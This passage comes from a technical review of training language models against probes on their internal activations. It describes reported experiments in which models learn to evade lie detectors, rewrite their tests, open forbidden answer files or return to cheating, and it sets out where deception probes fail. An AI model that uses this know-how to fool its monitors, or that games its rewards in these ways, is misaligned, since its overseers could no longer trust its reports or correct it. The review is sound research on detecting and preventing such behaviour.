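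Wu and Tang found much less change. After reinforcement learning, their directions for shortcuts, deception and awareness of evaluation all had a cosine similarity of at least 0.99 with those in the starting model. However, they tested models trained without the penalty. They also compared differences of means, whereas a fitted probe's direction can change just because the covariance of the activations has changed. Their check supports using the direction at the start of training but does not show that it stays accurate once the penalty is applied.

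A detached score can also go wrong without drift. The text a model writes affects its later activations, so training can favour wordings that happen to produce low scores.

A frozen reader is a fixed copy of the initial model that processes the text from the model being trained and supplies the activations for the probe. This prevents drift in the scores, because the same prompt and response always get the same score. In what Libon and colleagues call a frozen probe, by contrast, the classifier stays fixed but the activations come from the model being trained.

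Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, used a frozen reader to reduce false claims by Gemma-3-12B-IT, an open model from Google. One pair of probes locates factual claims and flags those that are probably false. The model then maintains, retracts or corrects each flagged claim, and another pair of probes grades its retractions and corrections. Prasad and colleagues trained the probes to reproduce the judgments of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a larger model that checked the claims with web searches. The reward multiplies the probe's score by ratings for legibility and substance, so an unreadable answer gets little reward even if the probe scores it highly.

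This work, like that of Fel and colleagues, comes from Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, explains that no gradient can flow through probes on a frozen copy of the model. The model therefore learns to write tokens that score well rather than to produce activations that fool the probes.

A frozen reader cannot detect everything an internal penalty might be expected to catch. If the accounting assistant's initial weights already represent concealment when someone mentions the logs, the frozen copy has those weights too, and a probe on it may detect the concealment. If the assistant develops a new way of concealing mistakes during training, a probe on the copy can detect it only through the text, as an outside judge would.

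### Four designs

The choice between an attached and a detached score is separate from the choice of reader, which gives four designs.

| Design | What the gradient can change | What it cannot do | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attached score, current model | The score of a fixed text, and also how often the model writes it if the loss includes the sampling term | Ensure that a lower score comes with better text | Libon and colleagues; one version of the number puzzle in Fel and colleagues |
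| Detached score, current model | How often the model writes each text | Target activations directly, or keep a text's score constant as they drift | Wu and Tang; another version of the number puzzle |
| Detached score, frozen reader | How often the model writes each text | Change the score of a fixed text, or respond to new internal processes that leave no trace in the text | Prasad and colleagues; the harmfulness method that Fel and colleagues favour |
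| Attached score, frozen reader | The probability of each possible token | The same limits as a detached score with a frozen reader | A control experiment in Fel and colleagues |

The probe penalty of Wong and colleagues also has no activation term, because the probe's yes-or-no output gives the optimiser no useful gradient.

Fel and colleagues tested three of the designs on the number puzzle. Their frozen reader was Qwen3.6-35B, a larger model with its own concept direction, rather than a copy of the 9-billion-parameter model being trained. Differences between the frozen-reader design and the other two could therefore come from the reader's size as well as from freezing it.

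A loss can train a model on a frozen reader's score by using the probabilities the model assigns to tokens instead of the tokens it samples. The score of a fixed text does not depend on the weights being trained, so the activation term is zero. Suppose two possible next tokens have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, and the frozen reader gives them scores of 0.9 and 0.1. The expected score is 0.34, and the optimiser can lower it by shifting probability towards the second token. The gradient reaches the model through its predictions, so the penalty is still on the output.

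Fel and colleagues used a similar loss to isolate the effect of the activation term. They first trained with the output loss alone, then added a hinge term on the model's activations and measured how much more the original probe deteriorated.

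## Whether the probed feature is the disposition

Every internal penalty lowers a score. To conclude that it also makes the accounting assistant less disposed to deceive, a developer needs four premises:

1. The disposition has an internal cause that is active when the model deceives.
2. The probe reads that cause.
3. The penalty removes the cause or stops it from affecting the output.
4. The change extends to conditions that training did not sample.

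The conclusion depends on every premise. If each premise had an 80% probability of being true, given that the earlier ones are true, the whole argument would have a 41% probability of holding.

Strictly speaking, the probed feature cannot be the disposition. An activation exists only while the model processes a particular text, but the assistant is disposed to conceal its mistakes even when nobody has mentioned the logs. At most, the feature is part of the mechanism that produces the deception.

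### Whether deception has a single cause

A model's output depends entirely on its activations, apart from the random draw of each token, so something in the activations must make a deceptive response likely. A penalty on one direction relies on the stronger claim that the same feature contributes to different kinds of deception.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found some evidence against this in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They measured detection by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen deceptive response scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A single universal probe raised the AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. The second figure is optimistic because they chose the probes after seeing the results, but synthetic experiments suggested that a developer who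 knew the type in advance could do about as well.

If different kinds of deception have different causes, a penalty aimed at invented figures may do little to stop an assistant from leaving its mistakes out of a report.

### What deception probes detect

The standard reference on how well probes detect deception is *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and pairs of examples in which the user told the model to pretend to be honest in one and dishonest in the other. The model's response was the same true statement in both, for instance that the blue whale is the largest animal, so the training data contained no actual deception. They fitted a logistic regression to the activations after layer 22 of 80, leaving out the last five tokens of each statement so that, at every token they used,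 the statement could still have ended truthfully or falsely.

They then tested the probe on responses that Llama wrote itself. In one scenario, Llama acts as a trader and hides its insider trading from its manager. The probe separated deceptive from honest reports with an AUC of 0.999. When the manager asked directly, the AUC was 0.974. The AUC was 0.983 when Llama followed an instruction to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly, and 0.964 when it played characters with a reason to lie. At a threshold that 1% of ordinary chat responses would exceed, the probe caught 95–99% of the deceptive responses.

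These are good results for such simple training data, but they are fragile. When moved two layers later, the probe caught almost none of the deceptive responses in either insider-trading test, although it still ranked them above honest ones fairly well. Honest responses in the test scenarios also often scored above the threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues think the probe responds partly to whether a scenario is related to deception. For example, an employee's honest confession that he had exaggerated his role in a project scored higher than almost all ordinary chat responses.

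The probe performed about as well as GPT-4o did from reading the transcripts alone. The deception was mostly blatant, so the experiment does not show that the probe can detect deception that isn't evident in the text.

More recent probes have passed harder tests. *Telling FIBS* (2026) trained probes only on contextual falsehoods and found that they also detected falsehoods a model tells about itself. The AUC for politically motivated falsehoods was at least 0.98 in every model but the smallest. Across eight models trained to have hidden goals, the median AUC of one probe was 0.908, though a baseline built on the model's own report reached 0.913. The probes did badly on only one of the eight, a model that had learned to underperform at mathematics, where the AUC was 0.63. This exception is worrying because deliberate underperformance is one of the things developers most want probes to detect.

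### What else a probe may detect

A probe can be highly accurate by detecting something that merely accompanies deception. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by asking three models factual questions in and out of character. For example, a model playing a flat-earther was asked whether the Earth is a globe. With Llama, most earlier probes separated the false answers from the true ones with an AUC between 0.86 and 0.94. But all the false answers, and none of the true ones, followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting the instruction.

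They therefore placed both answers after the instruction to play the character. The AUC of the probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions fell from 0.862 to 0.438, which is worse than guessing. The AUC of another probe, which uses the activations when the model answers "Did you lie?", fell from 0.901 to 0.328.

In a further test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. Every earlier probe but one rated the wrong answer as more truthful most of the time, and the exception ranked answers backwards in other tests. This suggests that some of the probes treat obedience as a sign of honesty, probably because models learn both in training. Penalising such a probe's score could teach a model to follow instructions more closely, including instructions to lie.

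Better training data helps. When von Klinski and colleagues added examples in which the false answer was the obedient one, their probe scored 0.976 with both answers in character. It also scored perfectly on the bracket test, as expected, since it was designed for that test. They expect to find more correlates, because on one model an earlier probe passed all three of their tests for known correlates and still scored only 0.171 with both answers in character.

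Researchers also disagree about what should count as deception. Von Klinski and colleagues label the flat-earther's answer a lie because it contradicts what the model says by default, though they grant that it is not a clear case of deception. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that describes misaligned models in human terms, labels similar cases honest, including sarcasm, a medieval peasant's mistaken beliefs and the translation of somebody else's lie. Deception probes often fired on these cases, which *Position* counts as false alarms. Whether a high score is correct can therefore depend on the definition. A developer who only monitors a model can review such cases, but a penalty on the score discourages all of them, including accurate translation.

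Tone and topic can also mislead a probe. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that probes trained only on neutrally worded examples fail after trivial changes of style. Adding four styles to the training data made the probes work on unfamiliar styles. Even these probes detected deceptive instructions whether or not the model's answer was false.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) describes an internal direction that accompanies cheating by coding agents. To check what it represents, the researchers looked for the internet text that activates it most strongly. One passage explains that manufacturers may design computers to be fast only in speed tests. This is decent evidence that the direction represents gaming a metric. But the passage only describes the practice, so the direction may respond to the topic of cheating as well as the act, and a penalty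 on it could also discourage a model from thinking about how people cheat.

### From detecting to causing

A probe can be accurate in every test and still detect only a by-product of the disposition. Suppose one internal process both produces a lie and activates a feature that nothing later in the model uses. The probe may detect that feature perfectly, and a penalty could eliminate the feature without affecting the lie.

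Researchers can investigate this by steering, which means adding a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations and observing whether the behaviour changes. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used both probes and steering, and found that a direction that detects deception may not control it. It also cites a similar case from Galeone and colleagues, in which the direction for whether a model recognises a subject was perpendicular to the direction for refusing to answer questions about that subject.

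Other directions pass the test. In a study of sycophancy, Fel and colleagues steered a model when a user objected to its answer. Depending on the sign and strength of the steering, the model changed its answer between 0% and 90% of the time. A random direction could reduce the rate only to 43%. This shows that the direction can control the behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that the model ordinarily uses that direction, since strong steering may set off other processes.

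### Why refusal depends on representing harm

Suppressing a direction may be a mistake even if it has a causal role, because the model may also need it for good behavior. For example, to refuse a harmful request, the model has to represent harmfulness in its activations and use that representation, without expressing harmfulness in its answer.

An invented example shows what can go wrong. Let h be how strongly the activations represent harmfulness, and suppose the model refuses with probability σ(4h − 2), where σ is the logistic function. For a harmful request with h = 1, the model refuses 88% of the time. If a penalty on the presence of the concept reduces h to 0.25 and the later layers do not change, the model refuses only 27% of the time. Further training could restore the refusals by making the later layers more sensitive to h, but the penalty itself does not push them toward that change.

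### Penalising reliance

Fel and colleagues propose penalising the use of a concept instead of its presence. They split the model at a chosen layer. The earlier part turns the input into an activation z, and the later part turns z into a single number g(z), such as the score of a job applicant. The penalty is the average squared response of g to a change along the concept direction v:

ω = E[ν²]

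There are several ways to measure the response ν:

gradient: ν = ∇g(z) · v

gradient × input: ν = (∇g(z) · v)(z · v)

shuffle: ν = g(z′) − g(z)

In the shuffle form, z′ is z with its coordinate along v replaced by that of another example. The gradient form measures the effect of a very small change in the concept, while the shuffle form measures the effect of a realistic swap. In both forms, v has length 1.

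Suppose a résumé screener computes g(z) = 3z₁ + 2z₂, where z₁ represents skill and z₂ represents gender. An applicant with z = (0.5, 1) scores 3.5. Replacing z₂ with another applicant's value of −1 lowers the score to −0.5, so the shuffle response is −4 and the penalty, its square, is 16. The gradient response is the derivative of the score with respect to z₂, which is 2, so its penalty is 4. If training changes the weight on z₂ from 2 to 0, both penalties fall to 0, but the activation is still (0.5, 1). The model still represents the applicant's gender but no longer uses it in the score.

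For a linear g with fixed activations, Fel and colleagues prove that all these penalties lead to the same solutions, provided that at least one of the best solutions to the task ignores the concept. Real networks are less tidy. The gradient × input form contains the factor z · v, so the model can also lower that penalty by no longer representing the concept, which is what a reliance penalty was supposed to avoid. (The section on how a penalised concept can survive covers what happened to the concept in their experiments.)

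### Birds on the wrong background

To test the method, Fel and colleagues built a set of 2,066 training images in which every landbird appears on land and every waterbird on water, so a classifier can label every training image correctly from the background alone. The test images show both types of bird on both backgrounds. They measured worst-group accuracy, the lowest accuracy among the four combinations of bird and background.

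The experimenters estimated the background direction from 64 other birds, each shown on both backgrounds, without giving the model labels for the kind of bird. They trained DINOv2, an image model, and recalculated the direction every 100 steps. Averaged over three runs, worst-group accuracy was 51.6% without a penalty, which is about chance. It was between 93% and 97.7% with the various penalties at the last layer, and between 85.9% and 93.8% with the penalties at an earlier layer.

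The result supports the last two premises in a simple setting. The labelled training images included no waterbirds on land, and the penalised classifier still handled that combination well. But the pairs used to find the direction did include it, so the developer had supplied unlabelled examples of the missing combination.

The choice of direction mattered more than the choice of penalty when the earlier layers were frozen. In one comparison, penalising the difference of means gave a worst-group accuracy of about 90%, while penalising the direction of a logistic probe gave about 80%. This fits the earlier geometric argument that the best direction for detecting a concept need not be the best direction to penalise.

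The developer also had to know that the background was the problem. Fel and colleagues relaxed this requirement using chest X-rays in which every patient with a collapsed lung also had a chest drain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into separate features, and asked a language model to rate how irrelevant 120 of them were to the disease. The prompt did not mention drains. Ordinary training gave a worst-group accuracy of 33.3%, and training on balanced data gave 56.0%. Penalties based on the language model's ratings matched or exceeded the balanced result in several cases. The test set had only 25 patients in each group, but the experiment suggests that a developer does not always need to name the concept in advance.

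### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

The language-model experiment is closer to the problem of changing a disposition. Blank and colleagues had found that preference training makes OLMo 3, an open language model, more sycophantic, although the training data look harmless. In the test, the model answers a multiple-choice question and the user then objects, for example by telling the model to acknowledge its mistake. The sycophancy score is the share of cases in which the model changes its answer.

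Most of the preferred responses in the training data came from a large Qwen model and the rejected ones from a much smaller Qwen model. The larger model is over ten times as sycophantic, and OLMo apparently picks up this difference from the data as a whole. When Fel and colleagues had a language model judge the responses, it marked fewer than 1% as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected than preferred. An output penalty on individual examples would therefore have had very few sycophantic responses to penalize.

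Their reliance penalty applied to the preference margin, which is how strongly the model favours the preferred response over the rejected one. They estimated the sycophancy direction from pairs of replies to a user's objection, one giving in and the other holding firm. With the gradient × input form, sycophancy stayed close to its level before preference training, and the model kept almost all the improvement on six benchmarks. This form also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters. The result for the largest model is the least certain, because ordinary preference training had made it only slightly more sycophantic.

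Three alternatives to the penalty worked roughly like a lower learning rate, reducing sycophancy by giving up some of the benefit of preference training: filtering the data, penalising individual responses, and instructing the model to be sycophantic during training (to reduce the pressure on it to learn the trait). A fourth, adding the sycophancy direction to the activations during training, did better than these but not as well as the penalty.

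Fel and colleagues also copied weights from the penalised model into the ordinary one. Replacing five consecutive layers near the penalised layer recovered up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy and changed average benchmark accuracy by at most 0.6 points. The penalty evidently changed a fairly specific part of the model.

It is less clear that the gradient × input penalty worked by reducing reliance on the concept. The shuffle form, which more directly tests whether a realistic change in the concept affects the output, did not prevent sycophancy. Fel and colleagues suspect that the shuffle form needs some visible trace of the behaviour in the data, whereas gradient × input steers weight updates away from sycophancy. If so, the successful penalty may work more by restricting what the model can learn than by correcting how it decides.

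The results extend beyond the training conditions in one respect. All the preference pairs were single exchanges, but the sycophancy test included a second turn with an objection. As with the birds, though, the developer had already used examples of such two-turn exchanges to find the direction.

### Applying a reliance penalty to deception

Neither experiment involved a model that lies or a behaviour with a hidden trigger. The sycophancy experiment also prevented a disposition from growing during training, which is probably easier than removing an existing one.

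A bird's background is irrelevant to its species, so a good classifier can ignore it completely, but the accounting assistant has to use its concept of deception to identify a forged invoice. Penalising all reliance on that concept would make the assistant worse at its job. A more sensible rule is that its report should not depend on whether anyone will keep the logs. The developer would then penalise reliance on the concept of being unobserved, but would first have to suspect that this concept matters.

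Even if the penalty targets the right concept, it may be zero on ordinary prompts when the disposition is present. Let u measure how strongly the assistant's activations indicate that nobody is watching, and suppose the tendency to report honestly falls by 5 × max(0, u − 2). If u stays between −1 and 1 on ordinary prompts, the gradient of this tendency with respect to u is zero, and swapping values of u between prompts doesn't change the tendency. Both penalties are therefore zero, but the remark about the logs might still raise u to 3 and cause the assistant to conceal its mistakes.

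An internal penalty, unlike an output penalty, lets the developer get around this by setting u to 3 artificially while the assistant processes an ordinary prompt and penalising any change in the report. The developer does not need to know which remark would have the same effect. Fel and colleagues did not test this method on a hidden trigger. It would work only if the trigger acts through the direction the developer has chosen, and in Gaperon-8B the Latin phrase apparently acted through directions unrelated to the one for ordinary French.

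## What training with probe penalties has achieved

Most experiments with probe penalties measure how often a model misbehaves after training, under conditions similar to those in training. Only tests on something training did not cover, such as a different task or an unfamiliar trigger, can give evidence that the model's disposition has changed. Some of the experiments below include a different task, but none includes a hidden trigger.

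### Choosing the least sycophantic answer

An early experiment used a probe to choose among finished answers. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, started from the problem that reward models fitted to human preferences often favour flattery. They trained a linear probe on a reward model's own activations to give each answer a sycophancy score S, which they subtracted from the usual reward R:

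R̂ = R − λS

The researchers set λ so that, across answers to the same prompt, the sycophancy term varied about three quarters as much as the reward. OpenChat-3.5, an open language model, then wrote up to 32 answers to each prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest R̂.

Papadatos and Freedman requested feedback on 300 poems. The user claimed to like the poem in some prompts and to dislike it in others, and GPT-4 judged whether the remark had made the feedback more positive. The gap between the two cases measures sycophancy. As the researchers chose from more answers, the gap widened when they selected by the ordinary reward and narrowed when they selected by R̂.

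The probe therefore ranked answers usefully, but nobody trained OpenChat in this experiment, so its disposition cannot have changed. Selection is also a mild form of optimisation. Choosing the best of 32 answers can make any particular answer at most 32 times as likely, a limit that reinforcement learning does not have. An answer that the probe wrongly scores highly, but that occurs only once in a million attempts, therefore stays rare under selection.

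### Lie detectors in preference training

Cundy and Gleave (2025), in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, trained language models, mainly Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They built a dataset of 65,000 conversations. Each gives the assistant some facts and a question, and includes one truthful and one deceptive answer. An answer counts as deceptive only if it contradicts the facts. In one example, a company's log shows that its app recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened.

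Their lie detector was a logistic regression on activations from the middle layer of the original model. They trained it on 5% of the data and used it to sort the remaining deceptive answers into those it caught and those it missed. Simulated human labellers then compared each deceptive answer with the truthful one. They valued a missed lie at 2, the truth at 1 and a caught lie at −1, and chose between answers with these probabilities:

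missed lie over truth: σ(2 − 1) = 73%

caught lie over truth: σ(−1 − 1) = 12%

(Cundy and Gleave give the lower figure as 5%, but 12% follows from their formula and matches *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025), a summary from their organisation, FAR.AI.)

The detector had no further role. One set of models was trained on the preferences with DPO, and another with GRPO, using a reward model fitted to the preferences. Because the detector was frozen and no gradients passed through its score, the model could either tell the truth or produce text that the detector already misjudged, which is called semantic evasion.

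With GRPO, how often the trained model lied depended on the detector's true positive rate, the share of lies it catches. The model lied in 8% of its answers when the detector caught 95% of lies, and in 93% when it caught 57%. The lying rate dropped abruptly as the true positive rate rose past roughly 70% to 75%.

A model that could not tell which lies would escape would have had no reason to lie this much. With a detector that catches 65% of lies, labellers would prefer a randomly chosen lie to the truth in only

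0.35 × 73% + 0.65 × 12% = 33%

of comparisons. By the same calculation, honesty becomes the better policy once the detector catches about 38% of lies. The models trained with GRPO nevertheless lied more than 85% of the time at true positive rates of 60–70%. They must have learned which lies the detector misses, and Cundy and Gleave confirm that these models' lies almost always escaped the detector used in training.

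In *Avoiding AI Deception*, raising the KL coefficient β from 0 to 0.5 reduced the rate of deceptive answers from as much as 95% to about 25% when the detector caught about 68% of lies. At very low values of β, the model gave every user nearly the same evasive answer about what "initial reports suggest". The KL term mattered much less when the detector caught about 91% of lies.

The KL term helped because the reference model was mostly honest. In the accounting assistant, which is deceptive from the start, the same term would help preserve the deception.

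DPO produced far fewer lies than GRPO. Its models lied in less than 25% of answers with realistic detectors and never in more than 65%. GRPO learns from the model's own answers (on-policy), which makes the detector's weaknesses much easier to find than learning from a fixed set of answers, as DPO does (off-policy). Cundy and Gleave suggest that the DPO models could hardly learn to exploit these weaknesses, since their rate of lying roughly followed the share of training comparisons in which the lie was preferred.

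DPO is the safer choice, even though the preferences rewarded undetected lies in every run. The DPO models stayed fairly honest because they were bad at finding those lies. When Cundy and Gleave gave GRPO a more accurate reward model, it generally produced more deception with the same detector. A more capable model might also need fewer examples to find lies that the detector misses.

All the test conversations came from the same dataset as the training conversations. The honest models rarely told one kind of lie in that setting, but it is unclear how they would behave elsewhere. The deceptive models provide firmer evidence that a detector can fail to flag a model that lies in nearly every answer.

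### Rewarding corrections of false claims

Prasad and colleagues also used a frozen reader, but they gave their probes a narrower job: grading Gemma's attempts to retract or correct false claims. They report 58% fewer false claims on 999 prompts held out from training. Much of this reduction came from the system around the model:

| Source of the reduction | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims to begin with | 10 |
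| Corrections inserted into an answer stop later claims from repeating or extending an error | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions resolve the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

To get the full 58% reduction, a developer has to run the probes alongside the model and choose the best of 32 candidate corrections for each flagged claim. The original Gemma model achieved a reduction of about 31% with the same monitoring and inserted corrections but no reinforcement learning.

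The 10 points are the best evidence of a changed disposition, because the reward graded only the corrections, but the model's first attempts also became more accurate. The effect is modest, and it is hard to say how far it extends because the held-out prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts.

The probes' clearest advantage was their low cost. About 360 training steps with probes cost about $2,500, which would have paid for only three to five steps if Gemini had checked every correction with web searches. The researchers used probes in place of a judge they could not afford to run throughout training. The saving is a good reason to use probes even if they are no better than a judge at influencing the model's disposition.

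### The forbidden answer file

Fel and colleagues' number puzzle, which includes an answer file the model is forbidden to open, provides better evidence of transfer. The model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. The prompt gives a range that contains the target but leaves out that the target is always the lowest number in that range. A model that notices this can earn the full reward without opening the file.

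Fel and colleagues ran each method three times, training for 150 updates with 512 attempts per update. They obtained the penalised direction in two ways. The first used a logistic probe trained on the model's own permitted and forbidden actions. The second used the difference of means between synthetic examples of honest and cheating solutions to software problems rather than to the puzzle.

Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the share of attempts that opened the file from about 0.15 to 1.00 within ten updates, and honest solving fell to zero. A penalty on a random direction had the same result, so subtracting an arbitrary score from the reward was not enough to stop the peeking. Every version of the probe penalty suppressed peeking within about ten updates, and the models eventually solved 96–98% of the puzzles honestly. This happened with both attached and detached scores, so changing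 the behaviour here did not require the gradient through the activations.

Before calculating the advantages, another control discarded every attempt that opened the file. It prevented cheating in only one of three runs, probably because discarding an attempt removes its reward but, unlike a penalty, does not make the attempt less likely.

Fel and colleagues did not test an obvious output penalty, which would subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever the model opened a particular file. That action is easy to detect without a probe. Without this control, the experiment shows that a probe penalty works, but not that the penalty had to be computed from activations.

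A model that has learned to aim for the lowest number in the range is solving the puzzles honestly, but it relies on a quirk of the environment. It might do worse on puzzles whose targets were elsewhere in the range.

### From number puzzles to chess

Fel and colleagues then gave the trained models 512 chess puzzles, again with the solution in a file that the prompt told them not to open. None of the models had trained on chess.

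| Training on the number puzzle | Opened the file | Solved honestly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Penalty using the model's own direction | at most 0.004 | 0.48–0.60 |
| Penalty using a frozen model's direction | at most 0.004 | 0.71 |

Some of the increase in honest solving comes from the drop in peeking alone. The untrained model did not peek at the file in 70% of puzzles and honestly solved 26% of all puzzles, so it solved about 37% of those where it did not peek. If it had stopped peeking, and the other puzzles were equally hard, it would have solved about 37% of the whole set. The penalised models did better than this, so training must have improved something else, perhaps how they work through a problem with tools. The frozen model's direction gave the best result, but the frozen model was also much larger.

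The penalty changed the models' disposition across tasks. They stopped cheating in a setting that neither the reward nor the penalty had covered. But that setting closely resembles the training setting, since both prompts forbid the model to open a file that contains the answer. The models may have learned to respect this kind of prohibition without becoming less inclined to cheat in other ways.

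Ward and colleagues found that the effect of an output penalty also transferred to new problems, but a kind of cheating that the penalty had never acted on became more common than in the starting model. Fel and colleagues measured only peeking and honest solving, so they could easily have missed a similar side effect. Ordinary training transferred just as readily in the opposite direction, which suggests that habits learned in one of these environments carry over easily to the other, whether or not the training uses a probe.

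### Refusing harmful requests

In the harmfulness experiment, Fel and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct edited to remove its tendency to refuse. The probe supplied the entire reward, and a KL term limited how far the model could change. Their preferred method used the difference of means between harmful and safe answers as a probe, read it from a frozen copy of the starting model, and used the result as a detached reward. They compared this method with the attached loss of Libon and colleagues, and with DPO on preferences from a judge that reads only text.

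The researchers trained for 50 updates. For each method, they then chose the least harmful saved version that kept 95% of the original model's general usefulness and answered 80% of a set of safe questions. The table gives the results for Mistral. Harmfulness is scored from 0 to 1. A "compliant opening" is the first words of a harmful answer, written by the researchers, which the model had to continue.

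| Method | Harmfulness | With a compliant opening | On a held-out set of harmful prompts | Unseen safe questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 91% |
| DPO with a text judge | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.38 | 91% |
| Attached probe | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Detached score, frozen reader | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 67% |

The frozen reader gave by far the lowest harmfulness, and the result carried over to held-out prompts. Part of this came from general caution, as the trained model refused a third of the safe questions that weren't used to choose the checkpoint. Refusals rose less for Llama, which answered 81% of these questions, down from 89% before training. Its harmfulness also fell to 0.01.

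When the answer began with a compliant opening, DPO reduced harmfulness much less, which suggests that it mainly taught the model to begin with a refusal. The model trained with the frozen reader stopped complying even after such an opening, so its change of behaviour was less superficial.

This advantage may come more from how the reward is spread across tokens than from the use of activations. The method penalizes each token for the harm that soon follows it. When the penalty extended over one or two tokens, harmfulness with a compliant opening was 0.05 to 0.12. When it extended over about 100 tokens, harmfulness rose to 0.33 to 0.47, which is not very far from the DPO result. DPO compares whole responses and cannot identify the harmful part. A text judge that scored each sentence might therefore recover much of the probe's advantage.

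The choice of direction also mattered. With a compliant opening, rewards based on fitted probes left harmfulness between 0.31 and 0.44, while rewards based on the difference of means left it at 0.04 or lower. This fits the earlier geometric argument for the difference of means.

Longer training made the models worse. After 400 updates for Mistral and 1,000 for Llama, they responded to harmful requests with long moral lectures or strings of refusal phrases, and answered only 40% and 58% of the safe questions, respectively. The score remained excellent throughout because the models had learned to produce bad text that scored well with the frozen reader. Long runs with the attached probe also produced degenerate text.

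Each result comes from a single run. The comparison is also somewhat uneven, because Fel and colleagues searched a wide range of settings for both probe methods but describe only one for DPO.

Goodfire, the company behind this work and that of Prasad and colleagues, has a commercial interest in the method. It presents using interpretability to guide training as a research agenda called "intentional design". The researchers disclose the excessive refusals and the failed long runs, but they also chose the tasks, the settings and the versions of competing methods, so independent replication would be especially valuable.

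### Cheating that comes back

Wu and Tang, at Rutgers University, provide some independent evidence, although on a different task and with smaller models. They trained Phi-4-mini (4 billion parameters) and Llama-3.2-3B on programming problems in an environment where the models could rewrite the function that tested their code.

Without a penalty, both models went through the same three phases in all five runs. For about ten steps they tried to cheat by rewriting the tests, but failed because the new tests still contained checks their code could not pass. They then mostly attempted honest solutions. After about 25 steps they cheated again and succeeded, this time with tests that only printed a message. A researcher who examined the models at step 20 might have concluded that they had stopped cheating.

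Whether and when the models returned to cheating depended on how much reward they could get from correct solutions. With easier problems, Phi-4-mini never went back to cheating, but Llama did. When Wu and Tang limited how many correct solutions could contribute to each update, both models returned to cheating sooner. A low rate of cheating on manageable problems is therefore weak evidence about what a model would do on harder ones.

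Wu and Tang compared the additive and multiplicative versions of their penalty with a method that removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes its training responses. They tested the trained models on new problems, again with access to the tests:

| Method | Cheating, Phi-4-mini | Cheating, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 78.9% |
| Direction removed while writing | 72.3% | 53.4% |
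| Additive penalty | 64.8% | 47.8% |
| Multiplicative penalty | 24.9% | 15.1% |

The multiplicative penalty also made the models better at solving problems honestly. Without access to the tests, Phi-4-mini solved 12.0% of the new problems after training with the penalty, compared with 1.2% after training with no intervention. Llama solved 5.1% and 1.9% respectively. The penalised models presumably had more honest solutions to learn from.

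Wu and Tang derived the direction from sentences unrelated to programming, so the concept of a shortcut evidently carried over from one subject to another. The evidence that training changed the models' general disposition to cheat is weaker. The cheating test used new problems but the same loophole, and on the other programming benchmarks the models had no access to the tests, so they could not cheat. Training substantially lowered the rate of cheating in the setting where it took place, but much cheating remained. The main comparison also includes neither a text judge nor a random direction, so it does not show how much of the improvement depended on the concept or on reading it from activations.

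### Capping activations instead of training

A developer can also use such a direction without training on it. Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios through Representation Engineering*, intervene while the model is running. If the activation h projects too far along a unit direction v for cheating, they reduce the projection to a threshold τ:

h′ = h − max(0, v · h − τ) v

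With τ = 2, the cap reduces a projection of 5 to 2 and leaves a projection of 1 unchanged. Meek and colleagues apply it to every reasoning token at layer 35 of Qwen3.5-27B. Their programming tasks have deliberately incorrect tests, so the model can pass only by cheating. They report that the interventions reduced cheating significantly with little loss of ability, and that directions obtained from programming tasks also reduced cheating in tasks without code.

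This transfer shows that the direction influences behaviour in more than one domain, which a penalty on the direction would also require. The model's weights are unchanged, so the transfer does not show a changed disposition. Meek and colleagues deliberately avoided training against their monitor because capable models may learn to disguise the activations it reads.

To construct one of their directions, they compared the model's activations when it decided to cheat with those during the rest of its reasoning, and did the same for moments when it declined to cheat. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity of 0.35, perhaps because the model was about to make a decision in both cases. Subtracting one from the other removed the shared part. A penalty on the original cheating direction might have discouraged the model from making any decision, including the decision not to cheat.

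A cap has one advantage over any training penalty, which is that it operates on every input, including those nobody anticipated. If the remark about the logs raised the accounting assistant's projection along the capped direction, the cap would take effect the first time someone made the remark. But the assistant would still be disposed to conceal its mistakes, and anyone who ran it without the cap would see the original behaviour.

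## Probe penalties and output penalties compared directly

Few experiments apply both kinds of penalty to the same model on the same task. Wong and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, using the programming task with the rewritable test function and two other environments. They penalized a Qwen3-4B response equally whether the probe or the text judge flagged it, and no gradient flowed through either score, so the main difference was whether they measured cheating in the model's internal representations or in its text.

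They ran each version ten times, with the training problems in a different order each time. A run counted as a failure if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's accuracy fell below half of what it was before training.

### Why both simple penalties failed

Most of the programming runs ended in cheating, whichever monitor was used. On new problems with the loophole closed, models trained against the judge solved 12.7%, slightly more than the untrained model and far fewer than models trained without a loophole. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than the untrained model.

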